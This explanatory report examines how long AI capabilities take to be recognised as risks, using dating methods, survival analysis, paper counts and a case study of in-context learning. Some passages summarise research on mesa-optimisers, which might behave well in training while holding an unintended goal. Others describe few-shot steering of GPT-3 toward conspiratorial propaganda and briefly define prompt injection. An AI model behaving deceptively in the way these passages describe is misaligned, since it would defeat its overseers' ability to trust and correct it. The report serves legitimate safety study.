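# The lag between a capability's first appearance in AI research and its recognition as a risk

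## What is the lag, and why does it matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often turn out to have abilities that nobody built into them on purpose. A researcher describes such an ability in a paper, or a user finds it by chance and posts the result, and months or years can pass before anyone writes that it could do harm. That interval is the recognition lag. It matters because testing AI systems, building safeguards and drafting rules all take time, and this work rarely starts before somebody has pointed to a risk. This report examines the lag for five abilities of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT: learning a task from examples in the input, reasoning in writing before answering, operating other software, writing and running code, and persuading people.

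### How an ability gets into a model, and into print

A language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, using an algorithm that corrects the weights after mistakes. They then train it further on chosen examples and reward the kinds of answers they want. To use the finished model, a person types a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a long document, and the model generates a text reply without changing its weights.

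The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that engineers do not write abilities into a model's weights by hand, and that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Somebody has to find the abilities by trying prompts, attaching tools or training the model a little more, which researchers call elicitation. A model can therefore be on sale for a long time before anyone discovers some of what it can do.

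Many findings of this sort first reach the public as preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has had them reviewed. On arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right category, but they do not referee it. *Authors and titles for January 2026*, the server's computer science listing for that month, contains more than 10,000 entries.

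Several groups read these papers or try out the models, and each sees something different. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle a model before anyone else. Academic safety researchers study how AI systems could fail or cause harm, mostly using models that others have trained. Security researchers attack software to find its weak points before criminals do. Hobbyists and ordinary users trade prompts and odd results on online forums. Governments follow the field through ministries and legislatures, and more recently through testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

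Much of what developers know never becomes public. According to Bengio and colleagues, the information that companies often keep to themselves includes safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. If a company's staff found a capability early and worried about it in private, the public record will date the start of the lag, its end, or both too late.

### The terms

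A capability is something that people can get an AI system to do, whether or not its makers intended it. Its first appearance is the earliest public, dated record of a system doing it, in a paper or elsewhere. Recognition is the point at which someone publicly treats the capability as a source of harm. It has four stages:

- **Named:** someone writes the risk down.
- **Demonstrated:** someone shows it on a real system.
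- **Measured:** researchers test for it repeatedly, with a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) or some other evaluation.
- **Governed:** a developer's policy or a law covers it.

The recognition lag then depends on three choices, the capability *c*, the risk *r* and the stage *s*:

lag(*c*, *r*, *s*) = date on which *r* reaches stage *s* − date on which *c* first appears

The length of the lag depends on which stage of recognition is measured. Suppose, as an invented example, that a preprint in January of year 1 reports that a model can work out where a holiday photograph was taken. In October, nine months later, a privacy researcher names the risk by writing that stalkers could use this. The following April, at fifteen months, someone demonstrates it by running the model on real social media pictures and finding home addresses. A benchmark appears in January of year 3, at twenty-four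 months, and in July, at thirty months, a developer forbids the practice in its terms of use. Nine months and thirty months are both correct figures for the lag, the first measured to the researcher's warning and the second to the developer's ban.

The stages can come in a different order. For example, a company can ban a use that nobody has measured. A different risk from the same capability, such as an army using it to choose targets, would have its own lags. If an essayist had warned that stalkers would use AI to read photos five years before any model could do so, the lag to the named stage would be minus five years. Even then, people may not have connected the old warning with the new system when it arrived.

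### Three delays

People who complain that society reacts slowly to AI may mean any of three delays. The first is a delay in noticing, between a capability's first appearance and when people beyond its discoverers know about it. The second is a delay in recognising, during which people know about the capability, and perhaps use it every day, but have not yet treated it as a possible source of harm. The third is a delay in acting, between recognition and a response such as a safeguard or a law.

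Noticing is slow because there are too many papers and elicitation is haphazard. Slow recognition is more surprising, because it can affect even an advance that everyone has heard of. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the example of reasoning models, which spend extra computation on intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 these models were a recent development with uncertain implications. Later that year Bengio, Clare and Prunkl were already calling them "background infrastructure", and they complained that this sort of normalisation makes it hard to keep a calibrated view of how fast capabilities grow. People can get used to a new ability before they have asked what it changes.

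Writing on AI policy mostly concerns the delay in acting. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that fewer than 100 days separated the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a law aimed at the risks of one model may arrive when several successors are in use. Some papers treat all three delays as one. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about AI that controls robots, defines governance lag as the gap between how fast the technology is deployed and how fast public institutions can "observe, interpret, and respond".

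The single term works for Liu's purpose, but it causes problems when the question is what would help, because the remedies differ. Closer reading of new research might shorten the delay in noticing and perhaps the delay in recognising, but it would not help a bill that has stalled in committee. This report therefore measures the lags in noticing and recognising, but not in acting. The governed stage involves both recognising and acting. A policy or a law is good evidence that someone with power over the technology takes the risk seriously, but part of the wait before it is due to the ordinary slowness of institutions, so a long lag to that stage does not by itself mean that anyone failed to see the danger.

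### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem is older than language models. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive.

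*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's argument as a formal dilemma and retells his example of the car. In 1908 designers could still have altered the car easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. AI has a version of it that is more abrupt than the car's, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download.

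Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a young technology's effects would fail, and recommended corrigible decisions instead, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma, and that more detailed accounts also cite corrigibility. But these writers seldom engage deeply with the rest of his argument, such as the advice to keep a range of technical options open. Genus and Stirling also recall his warning signs of an inflexible technology, which include large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A leading AI model has all three, since it now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

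The standard objection is that the dilemma offers only two conditions, ignorance and helplessness, when most technologies are somewhere in between for most of their existence. Croy compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990. Both were new in some sense, but forecasters could say far more about the second. Prediction comes in degrees, so it is sensible to find out how much is possible and act on that. Croy adds that Collingridge's own remedy, monitoring and correction, also needs some prediction, because nobody can decide how much to spend on it without a rough idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be.

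*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, makes the same objection from history. It argues that industrial countries have managed many technological risks fairly well since the 1970s, especially where a new technology did damage through a familiar mechanism. For example, a new industrial process still emits known chemicals, which regulators understand even if they do not understand the process. This seems to weaken the dilemma for some AI risks, such as fraud, where AI is a new means of committing an old crime. But the article also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, and one of them involves "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits language models fairly well.

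Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge was never very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", which is a further weakness for anyone who wants to measure these periods. Dating the recognition lag supplies part of the missing detail. The lag also ends sooner than Collingridge's early period, because someone can name a risk, or demonstrate it in a laboratory, well before the harm is visible in society. If there is a usable gap between ignorance and entrenchment, it would lie between that recognition and the visible harm.

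Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology changes faster than law. That reading obscures a difference, because a legislature can be slow to act on a danger that everybody understands, whereas in Collingridge's early period nobody can yet describe the danger.

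### Is a shorter lag worth having?

The argument for caring about the lag is that preparation takes time. Some protections are quick and cheap, and Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, concedes that developers can add those as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible. Karnofsky's examples of more demanding protections include making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests, which was an unsolved problem when the paper appeared, and securing a model's weights against determined thieves, which may need long planning and new capacity. Testing and agreeing on what would count as a worrying result also take time.

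Biological weapons show the benefit of recognizing a risk early. By 2024, they were already the first area for evaluation in Anthropic's written safety policy. In 2025, the company could not rule out that a new model, Claude 4 Opus, would give meaningful help with such weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps with their own models that year. None of the three companies had proof of danger, but they had test results they could act on because people had identified the risk beforehand.

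However, most capabilities are weak when they first appear. A model that does something once, in a laboratory, on examples chosen by its researchers, is seldom a threat, and some abilities never become one. Focusing on them takes attention away from other things. Early measures can also do harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and the 2026 report contains an example of how a rule can become outdated. Several governance schemes decide which models need extra scrutiny by the amount of computation used in training. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computation when the model answers, which a training threshold does not measure.

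Society also adapts to risks it had no warning of. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud, where early incidents might lead banks to invest in detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses grew large. On this view, a late start does little damage when harms arrive gradually and people can repair them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where harms would be severe, but it deliberately defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, in the expectation that researchers will still foresee those risks in time.

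A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Let *L* be the recognition lag, *P* the time needed to prepare a protection once someone has recognised the risk, and *D* the time from first appearance until the capability is strong enough, and widely enough available, to do serious harm. The protection is ready in time only if

*L* + *P* ≤ *D*

If a capability takes three years to become dangerous and the safeguard takes one year to build, a lag of up to two years does no harm. If the capability takes one year and the safeguard two, the safeguard will be late even if people recognize the risk immediately, so someone has to identify the risk before the capability exists. Karnofsky's proposal fits this second case because developers would commit in advance to what they will do if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

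People who want earlier warning tend to assume that *D* is short or *P* is long, and those who think early attention is wasteful tend to assume the reverse. The engineers who would do the preparation can at least estimate *P*. *D* is much harder to estimate, because a weak first demonstration is compatible with six months or ten years, and people have to decide how closely to watch a new ability before they know which it is.

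## How can the lag be dated and measured?

The recognition lag is easier to estimate than the time a capability takes to become dangerous, because both of its endpoints are in the past and usually left a dated record. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing which dates to count as first appearance and recognition. Someone who wants a long or short lag can usually get one by choosing suitable dates, so it is best to set the rules for choosing them before calculating any lags.

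No published study appears to have measured this lag across several AI capabilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how late tests might be in detecting a dangerous ability, but its delays are theoretical. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) come closest to measuring the lag in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors on which security flaws outside researchers should report, and compared the dates of those policies with the dates of academic papers and reported incidents. For model extraction, an attack that copies a model by sending it many queries, the delay was seven years, from the first academic attack in 2016 to 2023, when Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to ask for reports of it. The delay was much shorter for flaws specific to language models.

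These are attacks on AI systems, though, rather than capabilities, and the lag is measured until a company's policy covers them, which happens late. Piao and colleagues also warn that a gap in a policy need not be an oversight. The company may have been handling the problem privately or under its general rules.

### When does the clock start?

Piao and colleagues report that academics were already asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure. Counting from then rather than from the first extraction attack lengthens the lag from seven years to seventeen. Both figures are correct, but the longer one is almost useless because there was no extraction attack in 2006 to write a policy about.

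Almost every AI technique has an ancestor of this kind, and the ancestor usually has one too. This report therefore dates each of the five abilities from the first public record of a system demonstrating it. Earlier proposals and theoretical arguments belong in the history but do not mark the start of the lag, even if they now look prescient. A forum post that shows the prompt and the output is enough of a record. But if forum posts count as evidence of an ability, they must also count as evidence that someone recognized the risk. Otherwise the lag is measured from the first hobbyist demonstration to the first academic recognition of the risk, and comes out too long.

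Private disclosures need a separate date. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw and publish only after the company has had time to fix it. If a report reaches a company in May and the public in September, the public lag runs to September, and May is recorded alongside it as the date the company knew. Merging the two dates would hide the fact that the people able to act knew about the flaw four months before the public did.

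A paper can have several dates. The right one is normally the date of the first preprint version, provided that version already contained the relevant passage, because journals and conferences publish much later. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI systems, often has to estimate when researchers ran their tests. When a paper gives no test date, the audit assumes 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that is later, and then repeats its analysis with other values to see whether the results change. Any lag calculated from an assumed date should be checked in the same way.

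### When does it stop?

Measuring the lag also requires a rule for what counts as a warning, because somebody has warned about nearly everything. A text marks the end of the lag only if it connects a particular capability to a particular harm, so a general statement that AI could be misused does not count.

Recognition could still be dated from the first mention of a risk or from the start of sustained attention to it. A first mention may be a remark that nobody read. Sustained attention is closer to what most people mean by recognition, but it has no natural threshold, and a cutoff of five papers a year could give a different date from a cutoff of fifty. The named stage starts at the first mention because that is at least a definite event. The measured and governed stages then give some idea of when more than one person was worried about the risk.

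Drug safety has a longer record of this sort of dating. For drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched for the years of launch, first reported reaction and first withdrawal. They used the earliest report of harm they found, even if it was anecdotal, which was sensible because case reports were the evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals. The median time from launch was 8 years to the first reported reaction and 18 years to withdrawal. Drugs whose harms were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after the first report, which is a good reason to measure the two stages separately.

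Many dates are uncertain by weeks or months. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against replacing an uncertain date with the midpoint of its range, which can bias the result. It is safer to use the whole range when calculating the lag. If a capability appeared between January and March, and someone named the risk in October, the lag is between six and ten months. If somebody named the risk before the capability existed, the lag should be recorded as negative, not as zero. Epidemiologists also accept negative values for some delays, such as the time between one patient's symptoms and those of the person they infected.

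### Hindsight and lost records

A researcher who starts from a famous capability already knows what to look for, so an odd result in an old appendix can look like the first sign of it, even though readers at the time had no reason to single it out from hundreds of others. One test is whether a competent reader of the day, given only the document, could have said what the system was able to do. It also helps to look for results that seemed just as striking but came to nothing, because without them every precursor looks like a missed warning.

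More searching can only move a "first" date earlier, so searching harder for the first demonstration than for the first warning lengthens the measured lag, and the reverse shortens it. The two searches need roughly equal effort, and ideally a second person should check the dates, as one did for Onakpoya and colleagues.

Some records are unavailable because people delete posts, companies rewrite their web pages, and chat groups are closed to outsiders. The earliest available record of an event therefore gives only its latest possible date. The lag looks too short if records of an early demonstration are missing and too long if records of an early warning are, and researchers can seldom tell which has happened.

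Archived web pages can help date the lag, but the dates they give can be unreliable. Piao and colleagues used them to trace changes in policies, yet give two dates, March 2020 and June 2020, for what seems to be the same policy by the software company Asana. The policy invites reports of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Either date is surprisingly early, since they find wide discussion of such attacks only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The page may have kept an old date after someone added new text. A single archived page is therefore weak evidence of when something first appeared, unless another source from the same period supports it.

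### Risks that nobody has recognised yet

The easiest bias to miss comes from capabilities whose risk is still unrecognised. Their lags have no end date, so it is natural to leave them out. The table lists six hypothetical capabilities in a study that closes on 1 January of year 6.

| Capability | First appearance | Risk named | Lag, or time watched so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 2 | July, year 4 | 30 months |
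| B | January, year 2 | not yet | 48 months so far |
| C | January, year 3 | July, year 3 | 6 months |
| D | March, year 3 | March, year 4 | 12 months |
| E | January, year 4 | not yet | 24 months so far |
| F | April, year 5 | not yet | 9 months so far |

If the study drops B, E and F, the remaining lags are 6, 12 and 30 months, with a median of 12. That is too short, because B has already gone four years without anyone naming its risk. If the study instead counts the three unnamed risks as named on the closing date, the median rises to 18 months. This is still too short, because their real lags must be longer than the time observed so far.

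Statisticians call B, E and F censored: their lags are known to exceed some value, but not by how much. Survival analysis, which grew up around questions such as how long patients live after a treatment, can use that partial information. Its standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The estimated share of capabilities still unrecognised after a lag of *t* is

*S*(*t*) = product, over every lag *tᵢ* up to *t* at which someone named a risk, of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

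where *dᵢ* is the number of risks named at that lag and *nᵢ* is the number of capabilities that were still unrecognised, and still under observation, just before it. Each capability counts for as long as anyone has watched it and then drops out of the calculation.

| Lag | Still watched and unrecognised | Named at this lag | Share still unrecognised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 1 (C) | 5/6 = 0.83 |
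| 12 months | 4 | 1 (D) | 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.63 |
| 30 months | 2 | 1 (A) | 5/8 × 1/2 = 0.31 |

F leaves after 9 months and E after 24, so the second column falls faster than the third accounts for. The share of capabilities still unrecognised drops below one half at 30 months, which is the estimated median lag. The earlier estimate, which left out the unrecognised capabilities, was 12 months.

The estimate is very rough because it rests on six cases, and the last step depends on A and B alone. The method also assumes that capabilities which drop out of view would have been recognised at the same rate as those that stayed. That could easily be false in AI, where far more people look for risks now than a few years ago. The curve stops at 0.31, and the calculation cannot show whether B is a danger that everyone has overlooked or is harmless.

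Medicine has real data with this feature. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study in which half of all new "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on American drug labels, came within seven years of a drug's introduction. But the estimated probability that a drug would get such a warning or leave the market within 25 years was only 20%. The seven-year figure applies only to a minority of drugs, so it shouldn't be read as the usual time for a drug's dangers to emerge.

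*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a median of 2.2 years from approval to the first safety action by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 52 cancer drugs in the study, 36 had such an action, and the median seems to cover only those. If so, the median for all 52 would be between 2.2 and 3.8 years, because three quarters of the 36 had an action within 3.8 years, and those 27 drugs are just over half of the 52.

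### Risks that never make the list

The Kaplan–Meier method needs a list of AI capabilities that includes those not yet recognised as risks, and no such list exists. Researchers choose capabilities such as in-context learning and tool use for study largely because people came to worry about them, and they have no obvious reason to include a capability whose danger nobody has noticed.

This is called right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate it with a sample of people who had died of Covid-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in less than 5. The sample therefore makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it is, especially for the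 most recent cases. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of the average Covid-19 incubation period that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 after correction, enough to lengthen the implied quarantine from 10 days to 14. They add that the uncorrected average can be up to 50% too low in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays. New AI abilities have also been arriving at a growing rate.

The same problem may affect the study of withdrawn drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner a report of harm followed, and they attribute most of this trend to better monitoring. They may well be right, but the delays in their data would appear to shorten even if monitoring had never improved, because a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, while one launched in 1960 had half a century.

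A partial remedy is to run the Kaplan–Meier calculation backwards from the date of recognition. Seaman and colleagues show that this estimates how lags are spread among cases recognised within the longest period the data could have captured, but not how many cases take longer. Five AI cases are too few for this method anyway, so their lags are best read one at a time. Their average is not the typical lag for AI, and shorter lags among the later capabilities would not by themselves be evidence that people have become quicker to see risks.

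A better study would list every new ability that researchers reported in, say, 2022, whether or not it seemed to matter, and follow each one forward until somebody named a risk or the study ended. Epidemiologists call this a forward cohort, and Charniga and colleagues recommend analysing delays in this direction where possible. The work would be tedious, and most of the abilities would presumably prove harmless, but it would supply the missing cases.

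### Counting papers

Researchers can use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to count the papers on a topic each year and date when the number rises. This avoids picking cases by hand. Because it dates the rise, it measures sustained attention rather than first mention.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early count of this kind. They wrote separate search queries for 11 areas, including fairness, privacy, value alignment and reward hacking (a system gaming its own measure of success), and adjusted them until about 90% of the results in Scopus were relevant. They then ran the queries on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. Activity rose significantly from 2015. AI ethics had been growing since 2003, while AI policy had almost no papers until 2018. They acknowledge that the count misses blogs and work that organisations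 chose not to publish, which make up a good deal of the work in AI safety. Part of the rise is also probably ordinary research on making software explain itself, since the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common techniques.

Later counts show that the field has grown but differ on when. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports increasing growth since 2016. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research on new technologies, uses a very broad definition and finds an especially big jump in 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles came out between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over those years but was still only about 2% of all AI research. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, American organisations contributed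 to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 in total. These data cover only English-language articles, which matters more as Chinese organisations publish more. Their English-language output grew by 365% in that period, compared with 66% for American organisations.

The newest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), is narrower. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Silva and Oduro place the turning point between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. But the date depends on whether one measures the share of safety papers or their number. The share grew fastest in 2024, by 2.5 percentage points against 2.4 in 2025, while the number grew most in 2025, by 702, partly because the conferences themselves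 were growing.

Some counts show a rise in 2015 and others in 2024 mostly because they define the research differently. ETO wrote its own definition because no authoritative one exists. Silva and Oduro call the definition a design choice, and they exclude general work on reliability and explanation, which made up much of the earlier counts. The classification is also uncertain. When a second model repeated the step that decides whether safety or ethics is central to a paper, it agreed with the first 85% of the time, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.46, where 1 is perfect).

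Such counts also arrive late. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from 2026, brings the data up to 2024. A worse problem for dating a single risk is that the numbers become tiny. In six years of papers, Silva and Oduro found 11 mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities and one mainly about biological risk. Anthropic's safety policy already covered biological weapons by 2024, so using a rise in conference papers to date the recognition of that risk would have placed it years after a leading developer had acted on it.

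## How long did in-context learning take to be seen as a risk?

Paper counts are too coarse to date a single risk, so the dates for in-context learning have to come from individual papers and forum posts. The lag ranges from minus eleven months (the risk was recognized before the ability appeared) to about 22 years, depending on which sources mark the start and end. The range is this wide because people disagree about when the ability first appeared and have attached several different risks to it.

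### How a network with fixed weights can learn

A model learns in context when it picks up a task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a test in which each line of the prompt has a word with stray punctuation between its letters, an equals sign, and the same word cleaned up. The last line stops at the equals sign, and the model has to supply the clean word without being told the rule. If the next prompt has pairs of English and French phrases instead, the same weights produce a translation. A prompt with several solved examples is "few-shot", a prompt with one is "one-shot", and a prompt with only an instruction is "zero-shot".

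This is less mysterious than it sounds, because the output depends on the input as well as the weights. As a model reads, it computes a great many temporary numbers, called activations, from the text so far. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at the last word draw on the activations from earlier words, including the solved examples. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time, carries a memory forward instead:

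(prediction, new memory) = *f*(latest input, old memory; weights)

The memory changes with every input, even after training, and whatever the network has picked up disappears when the memory is cleared.

For this to work, the weights must encode a way of learning. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a report from DeepMind, explain why training can produce one. They use dice, but coins are simpler. Suppose developers train a network to predict coin tosses, with a new coin of unknown bias for each sequence. Memorising any one coin's bias would be useless. If all biases are equally likely, the best forecast after *h* heads in *n* tosses is

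P(next toss is heads) = (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After seven heads in eight tosses, the formula gives 8/10, or 0.8. Training to reduce the average error pushes the network towards this formula, and the network then adapts to new coins, although nobody programmed it to estimate a bias. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

### When did it first appear?

Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues trained recurrent networks to learn in this way in 2001. In May 2016, Adam Santoro and colleagues did the same for images, with a network that could sort unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing a few of each. That November, "RL²", by Yan Duan and colleagues, and "Learning to reinforcement learn", by Jane Wang and colleagues, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Each group trained a recurrent network on many related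 tasks, with the network's past actions and rewards as input. The network could then learn a new task from experience with its weights frozen.

All of these researchers were trying to build a system that learns to learn, but language models acquired the ability as a by-product of predicting the next word. The first clear record is from February 2019, when OpenAI gave GPT-2 a prompt containing pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a sentence to translate. GPT-2 translated poorly. From French to English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. The researchers were surprised that it worked at all, because they had filtered nearly all the French out of the training text. They also tried putting sample questions and answers in the prompt, and GPT-2 then answered 4.1% of a set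 of factual questions correctly.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, counting any case in which earlier parts of a sequence help a model predict later ones, even matching a pronoun with its noun. This definition is reasonable for studying the ability's roots, but it makes almost every network with a memory an in-context learner, so it gives no useful start date. If in-context learning means picking up a task from context, it dates from 2001 at the latest for neural networks in general, and from February 2019 for language models.

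### What GPT-3 could do, and what OpenAI worried about

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it on dozens of tasks without retraining it for any of them. Few-shot prompts usually contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's context window.

| Task (% correct) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
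|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Analogies from the SAT college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Adding two four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Spelling a reversed word forwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The fourth row is the best evidence that GPT-3 was learning something from the prompt, because text with a symbol after every letter is rare and the model could hardly do the task without examples. The first row is much weaker evidence, since the facts must have been in the weights already. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, few-shot GPT-3 averaged 71.8, a little above an older model retrained for each test (69.0) and far below the best system (89.0). On one of those tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.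 Brown and colleagues wrote that few-shot learning might range from recognising a task seen in training to learning a new one from scratch, and that this might differ between tasks.

GPT-3 was the first model in which few-shot learning was strong enough to be useful. Dario Amodei's press statement for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes the ability as a new capability that "emerged" from the larger model, which overstates its novelty given GPT-2's results. The paper itself presents GPT-2 as an earlier attempt at the same thing.

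The paper also has a section on misuse, a serious effort for its time, which lists misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. OpenAI had been monitoring forums where people discuss malware and fraud, and had found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no successful deployments. It had also consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no sign that well-resourced groups, such as those working for states, had changed their operations. The section links the danger to the quality of the text, and cites an experiment in which people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time.

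The misuse section of the GPT-3 paper never mentions few-shot learning, even though the paper's news experiment depended on it. Without examples, GPT-3 often treated a proposed headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it, so the researchers put three real articles in the prompt to get a fourth in the same style. The misuse section reports the analysts' view that language models were not worth much investment, partly because methods for controlling their content were "still at a very early stage", but few-shot learning, the paper's main result, was such a method. *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3*, by the security company NCC Group, makes the related complaint that the word "security" occurs only once in the GPT-3 paper's 75 pages, and then only by analogy.

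Two terrorism researchers from outside AI research identified and demonstrated the risk for extremist propaganda within four months, in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, September 2020). They had already tested GPT-2, which needed a large collection of texts and 10 to 12 hours of training to imitate extremist manifestos, and could then write little else. GPT-3 needed only a few short samples in the prompt. When they asked it about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, its answers were neutral and mostly accurate. After they put three slanted questions and answers before the same questions, its answers became consistently conspiratorial. McGuffie and Newhouse identified this ease of steering as the main change from GPT-2. Their samples show what GPT-3 could write, but not whether it would persuade anyone.

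### The fear of a learner with its own aim

More than a year earlier, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had described a stranger danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). During training, an algorithm searches for weights that score well on a goal the developers have chosen. It could find a network that runs a search of its own, guided by a goal that nobody chose. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser because it sits below the training algorithm, and "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".

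Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a system trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. It might acquire the goal of reaching doors or the goal of reaching red things, and it would behave the same in training with either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, a system with the goal of reaching red things would competently go to the wrong place. They also feared that a more capable mesa-optimiser might behave well during training without sharing its developers' goal.

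Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Seeing a model learn from its prompt therefore doesn't show whether it is a mesa-optimiser. But they cited RL² as one of the papers showing that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms, which connects a demonstrated capability with a particular harm. They thus named the risk in June 2019, though they added that current systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

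Two earlier discussions are candidates for that date. People concerned with AI safety had already discussed "optimization daemons", but that idea grew out of thinking about humans and evolution. Ortega and colleagues came closer in May 2019, when they argued that a network can start learning to learn without anyone giving it a range of tasks. They reasoned that a network with a finite number of internal states must keep returning to some state as it reads an endless stream of data, and that each stretch of data between returns is like a new task to the network. Developers cannot easily control what the network learns to learn, and Ortega and colleagues called the possible "undesirable emergent properties" an open problem in AI safety. They did not name a particular harm, so their report does not end the lag.

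Later that year, a reader on an AI safety forum asked why people were treating this as a case of mesa-optimisation when the report does not discuss search inside the trained network. Someone replied that a learning algorithm is a kind of search, so a network that acquires one without anyone intending it is exactly the case to worry about. But a learning algorithm need not involve search. A network that follows the coin formula learns each coin's bias just by counting heads and tosses. Whether in-context learning involves search depends on how the particular network does it.

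### The dispute of August 2020

In August 2020 Adam Scholl posted notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, and on a 2018 paper by Botvinick's group that built on Wang's work. The group had used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a series of related tasks. The network had acquired a second learning algorithm that ran in its activations, so it kept improving even with its weights frozen. In one task, the chances of reward were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. The network learned faster in the volatile periods, as people do, and its learning rate ended up very different from that of the algorithm that had trained it. Botvinick described the second algorithm as emerging "out of thin air" and thought it would appear whenever reinforcement learning trained a system with memory on a series of similar tasks.

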